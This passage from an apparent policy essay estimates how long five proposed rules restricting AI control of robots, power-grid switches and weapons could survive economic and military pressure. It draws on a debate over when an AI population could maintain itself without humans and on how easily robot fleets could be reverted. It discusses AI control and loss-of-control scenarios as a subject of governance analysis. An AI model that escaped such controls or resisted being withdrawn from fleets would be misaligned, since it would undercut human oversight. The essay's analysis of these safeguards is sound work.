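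Moving workers is harder than this arithmetic suggests. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where a robot does 99 per cent of the work. Someone with the right skills still has to be at the mine to do the other 1 per cent. Lee also doubts that robots will be cheap to keep running, and a robot that goes back to the factory each week with a worn elbow motor won't replace a worker, even if its software is very good.

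The two debaters are forecasting a very late milestone, an AI population that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. Lee expects that even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human, producing 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair will take 10 to 20 years. Lee admits to having been too optimistic six years earlier, in writing that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere.

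How long the five rules can last depends mainly on whether anyone could hold back once such growth became possible. Binder thinks no one could, because if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and if the United States banned them, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base. This is a strong argument that the full ban would not last through an industrial explosion. It is a weaker argument against narrow rules, because a country could fill its factories with robots while keeping frontier models away from its power grid.

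It also doesn't give a date. Binder leaves open whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and calls a few years of delay in adopting it a "rounding error". That is reasonable when studying the long-run economy, but a few years may be all that a restriction on robots could gain.

### Which fleets could change back

How hard it is to drop a product depends on more than how widely it is used. An operator could replace the model overnight on some fleets, but nobody could do so on others.

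Hosted planners are the easiest to remove, because the developer can stop answering requests. Fleets with one owner and remote updates are nearly as easy. Amazon could take FAR-1 off 5,000 robots with a software update if it kept the older programs ready. But a fleet that depends on a remote server can also fail by accident. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) describes internet-connected beds that got stuck during an AWS outage. A robot maker that wants to avoid this will put a working model on the robot, and the developer can then no longer withdraw it quickly.

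A technician has to change robots that run without a connection in person. If each technician can change eight robots a day, 500 technicians would need 25 working days for 100,000 robots. At $200 a visit, the job would cost $20 million, which is small compared with the $2.75 billion a year that owners would lose. Finding robots that owners have resold or moved, and persuading the current owners to let a technician in, would be harder than paying for the visits.

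Downloaded weights are harder still, because an owner could reinstall the model that evening from another copy.

Workplaces are the slowest to change. Alt and colleagues note that companies have already redesigned warehouses and ports around what machines do well, and they expect the same elsewhere. They compare this to cities built for cars, which planners have struggled for decades to adapt for anything else. Once machines take over the work, people also lose the practical skill to do it or even supervise it.

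However, a building may depend on robots without depending on a particular model. A warehouse designed around Amazon's shelf-carrying robots could keep running without its language models, but a warehouse with no aisles for people, where only a VLA can handle the range of goods, could not. Inspectors could ask what would do the work at any new site if its model stopped tomorrow.

Nusca covers reports that Amazon expected automation to save about 30 cents an item and let it avoid hiring 160,000 people by 2027. Most of that automation has nothing to do with language models, but it shows how machines become harder to drop over time. Amazon would have to replace them partly with people it never hired, and a company can reassign workers it still employs much faster than it can recruit and train 160,000 new ones.

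### If most robots keep running small models

A defender of the frontier-model ban could accept all of this and still expect the ban to last for decades. Most robots run small models, and frontier models are still poor at driving motors directly. If specialised models remain better at moving robots, millions of robots could operate without a frontier model controlling their motors, and their owners would lose little by complying with the ban.

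According to Le Monde Informatique, Amazon claims that FAR-1 is better at both manipulation and navigation than the vision-language models on which several robot systems are built. The Robot Report gives similar claims from the startup Generalist AI, which says its GEN-1 model raised average success on a set of tasks from 64 to 99 per cent, worked about three times as fast as current methods, and needed only an hour of robot data for each result. A factory with a model like these has little reason to break a rule to connect a frontier model to its robot arms.

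This is a good reason to expect the motor-command ban to last longer than the full ban. But it isn't a reason to expect the frontier-model ban to last, because that ban also covers planning. Google already sells a planner from its Gemini family, and Binder notes that large language models now supply high-level control for robot arms, drones and robot dogs. Most of these machines use small models to control movement and a larger one to generate instructions for them.

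Small models also keep improving. At the pace Epoch AI estimates, an ability that worries people in a frontier model today could run on a robot's own computer in about a year, without anyone breaking the ban.

Models that move robots are also getting larger. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more robot data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept learning. Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data, according to *GEN-1*. That is nearly eight times the operating hours that Agility's Digit robots had logged by September 2026. Like robot models built from video models, a model trained from scratch this way might fall outside the full ban.

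So small models could keep two of the rules formally intact for a long time, even as the abilities that worry people reach robots after a delay of about a year.

### Estimates for the five rules

The ranges below are the author's judgements, not the output of a model. Each gives the number of years from the end of 2026 until a rule passes all three marks, and is meant to contain the true number about two times in three. The lower ends allow for AI progress continuing at its recent speed, and the upper ends allow for delays from gearboxes, repairs and the other causes Lee describes.

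The named-actuator ban has two rows because how long it can last depends so much on the machine. Grid operators would lose little by complying, but armed forces would compare their losses with what a rival might gain. For weapons, the cost mark therefore means a serious military disadvantage rather than a number of robots.

| Rule | Present status | Years left | Main assumption | Event that would change the estimate |
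|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | On sale and out of one party's hands, but still cheap to drop | 2 to 5 | The 3,000 or so robots now in use at least double every year | Developers stop building robot models from language models, so the ban covers few new robots |
| Frontier-model ban | On sale by most definitions, but still cheap to drop | 3 to 8 | Owners can replace a frontier planner with a weaker one at little cost | Household robots that need a frontier planner sell in large numbers, which would shorten it |
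| Motor-command ban, covering signals to joints | No product on sale breaks it | 4 to 12 | Companies keep the planner and the VLA separate | A developer sells one frontier model that plans and also drives joints in real time |
| Site-and-task limits | No general permit system, but any government could create one | 5 to 15 where permits exist by 2029 | Governments act before robots are common in homes | A large country lets households use robots for any task without a permit |
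| Named-actuator ban on power-grid switches | No known product breaks it | 10 to 30 | Operators can do the work without frontier models | A grid operator comes to rely on frontier-controlled robots for routine repairs |
| Named-actuator ban on weapons | No confirmed product, though outsiders can't check classified systems | 2 to 10 | The major military powers don't agree on a treaty | Those powers sign a treaty with inspections, or one side wins a war with such weapons |
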